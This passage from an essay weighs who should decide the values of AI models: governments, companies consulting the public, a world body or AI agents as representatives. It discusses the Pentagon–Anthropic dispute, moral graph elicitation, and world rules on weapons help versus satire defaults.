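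Most governments, however, would have little bargaining power. OpenAI observes that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models. The governments that host the developers have far more influence, and Abiri describes a dispute that illustrates this. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

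Abiri concludes that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions, so that the answers do not depend on one chief executive's courage. The dispute also supports the fourth premise. One of Anthropic's two limits protected Americans from surveillance, and the department answers to an American electorate. Neither side represented an Indonesian whom the US government might watch with the same model.

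Companies could also keep the power to decide but consult the public more seriously. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly 50%. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri treats the other half as divergence and criticizes Anthropic's 2026 constitution for not mentioning the experiment.

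The experiment shows that public drafting is feasible, but Abiri makes too much of the 50%. Two documents can each contain principles that the other lacks without contradicting each other. The participants were also all Americans, so the experiment doesn't show what a Nigerian or Indonesian public would have written. Mushkani and colleagues place company-led processes on the second of four tiers of participation, just above ordinary consumer choice, because the company still controls the model's behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh also wants citizens and users to take a more active part, and criticises the tendency to treat political questions about AI as technical ones.

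### The power of a world body

Giving a world body all these choices would concentrate power further, because its mistakes would affect every assistant at once. Control of AI values could also let the body influence the opinions of the voters who were supposed to control it, because people increasingly ask assistants to explain politics. Earlier critics of world government did not have to consider this advantage.

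According to Abiri, Claude's constitution instructs the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A body with full authority over AI values could delete that safeguard from every compliant model.

These dangers are a reason to give the body a narrow mandate. The founders could limit its power to a short list of prohibitions, forbid it to regulate how assistants discuss its own work or elections, and require it to preserve competition among developers. They would also have to consider enforcement, because stopping people from using altered models at home would require the body to monitor private computers. Some monitoring of very large computing facilities may be justifiable to prevent a pandemic, but searching people's laptops for a model that writes jokes about a prophet would not be.

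### Could AI make world democracy easier?

AI might remove some practical obstacles to a world assembly. With good automatic translation, many members of the 2021 Global Assembly would not have had to wait for interpreters, though jokes and sacred terms would still translate badly. Automatic translation could also let members read other countries' news and court decisions, which would help create the public debate that Grimm thought impossible without a common language.

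AI could also help a parliament of 800 members hear from more people. A model could sort messages from a member's seven million constituents and identify arguments she had missed. But if she works 2,000 hours a year, she has only about one second a year for each constituent, so she would have to trust the model's choice of what to show her.

Edelman and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of AI. By "full-stack alignment" they mean aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, together, with what people value. They think ordinary surveys record too little, because a preference for one answer over another doesn't include the reason for it. One method they describe, moral graph elicitation, is meant to recover those reasons:

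1. A language model interviews people about a difficult request and asks what they would pay attention to in responding.
2. It turns their answers into descriptions of values, filtering out slogans and preferences that are only a means to something else.
3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser, in that situation, by moving from one value to another.
4. An algorithm combines these judgements into a graph and identifies the values that the group considers wisest.

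In one case, people first wanted ChatGPT to tell a girl, "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they cared about whether she could consult a trusted mentor or connect the choice to her own faith. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is encouraging, because a democracy needs losers who accept the result. The method might show that some people who want an assistant to refuse to write satire mainly fear for their safety, while some who want it to help mainly want to criticise the clergy. An assistant could often respect both concerns. But the American participants were not facing a law that would take something from them. A believer may also deny that other people's judgements about wisdom are relevant to blasphemy, and the third step would then count him as one more losing vote.

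### Representation by AI agents

Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could act as democratic representatives. They expect AI systems to act much faster than human regulators can respond. For example, before residents have time to object, a company's system might obtain permits for a project that would displace many of them. Agents that understood the residents' values could negotiate restrictions immediately and give reasons that people could audit afterwards. Chalkidis describes a related 2022 proposal by the AI researcher Jan Leike, "simulated deliberative democracy", for aligning AI systems with society's values.

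AI agents would address Dahl's point about time, since millions of them could exchange arguments in a day, but they would not settle who has authority. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that agents which extrapolate from people's past preferences lack accountability, and that people may change their minds when circumstances change. They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical. Voters can remove a human representative who misjudges them, but replacing an agent achieves little if the same company supplies every replacement.

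Using AI agents to represent the public in decisions about AI values could also be circular, because the companies that train the agents may influence the public's decision about how companies should train AI. Independent developers, open models, and a right for every person to inspect and overrule her agent could reduce this problem. An agent would also need information about its user's beliefs. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook, warns that surveillance and profiling threaten the privacy on which democratic participation depends. A government could seize a detailed record of a dissident's religious views from her agent, whereas a secret ballot does not require her to explain them.

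Even assistants that only inform voters could distort a close decision. Suppose 40% of voters read summaries from the same assistant, and a slight slant moves 3% of those readers from no to yes. The yes vote rises by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points, enough to turn a 49–51 defeat into a narrow victory. Mistakes by many independent sources would partly cancel out, but a slant in one widely used source pushes all its readers in the same direction. Citizens who always let an assistant weigh the arguments for them might also lose the practice they need to notice the slant.

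AI is most useful to a world assembly for tasks that people can check, such as translating, finding relevant evidence and writing several independent summaries of submissions. Letting AI agents vote would save more time, but it would weaken the claim that people had authorised the result.

### Weapons and satire

AI's worldwide reach considerably strengthens the case for a common decision on a fixed limit on help with mass-casualty weapons. Potential victims cannot protect themselves by choosing another assistant, and the availability of other assistants makes the danger worse. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the limit must bind developers before they release a dangerous model. It must also bind Chinese developers, whose open models people download and alter around the world.

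This supports a binding world rule more clearly than it supports a world parliament, since a treaty could impose the ban without waiting for an elected chamber. The public has a stronger claim to a say in the details. For example, a strict limit might slow vaccine research that matters most to poor countries, so their people have good reason to want influence over how strict it is.

For the satire default, the argument mostly fails at the third premise, because users can get around the default in several ways. A single worldwide decision would reduce the variety among countries and assistants, and most people would gain little from that decision.

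AI's worldwide reach supports giving common institutions the more modest role of keeping those alternatives available. They could require companies to disclose omissions, as OpenAI promises to do, and to let adults change defaults for private use. Governments that punish blasphemy would object that this favours free expression, and they would be partly right. But the dissident would depend less on one company's promises. The believer would still have a complaint about satire that other people publish, though even a world vote to make AI refuse to write it could not stop comedians from using altered models at home.
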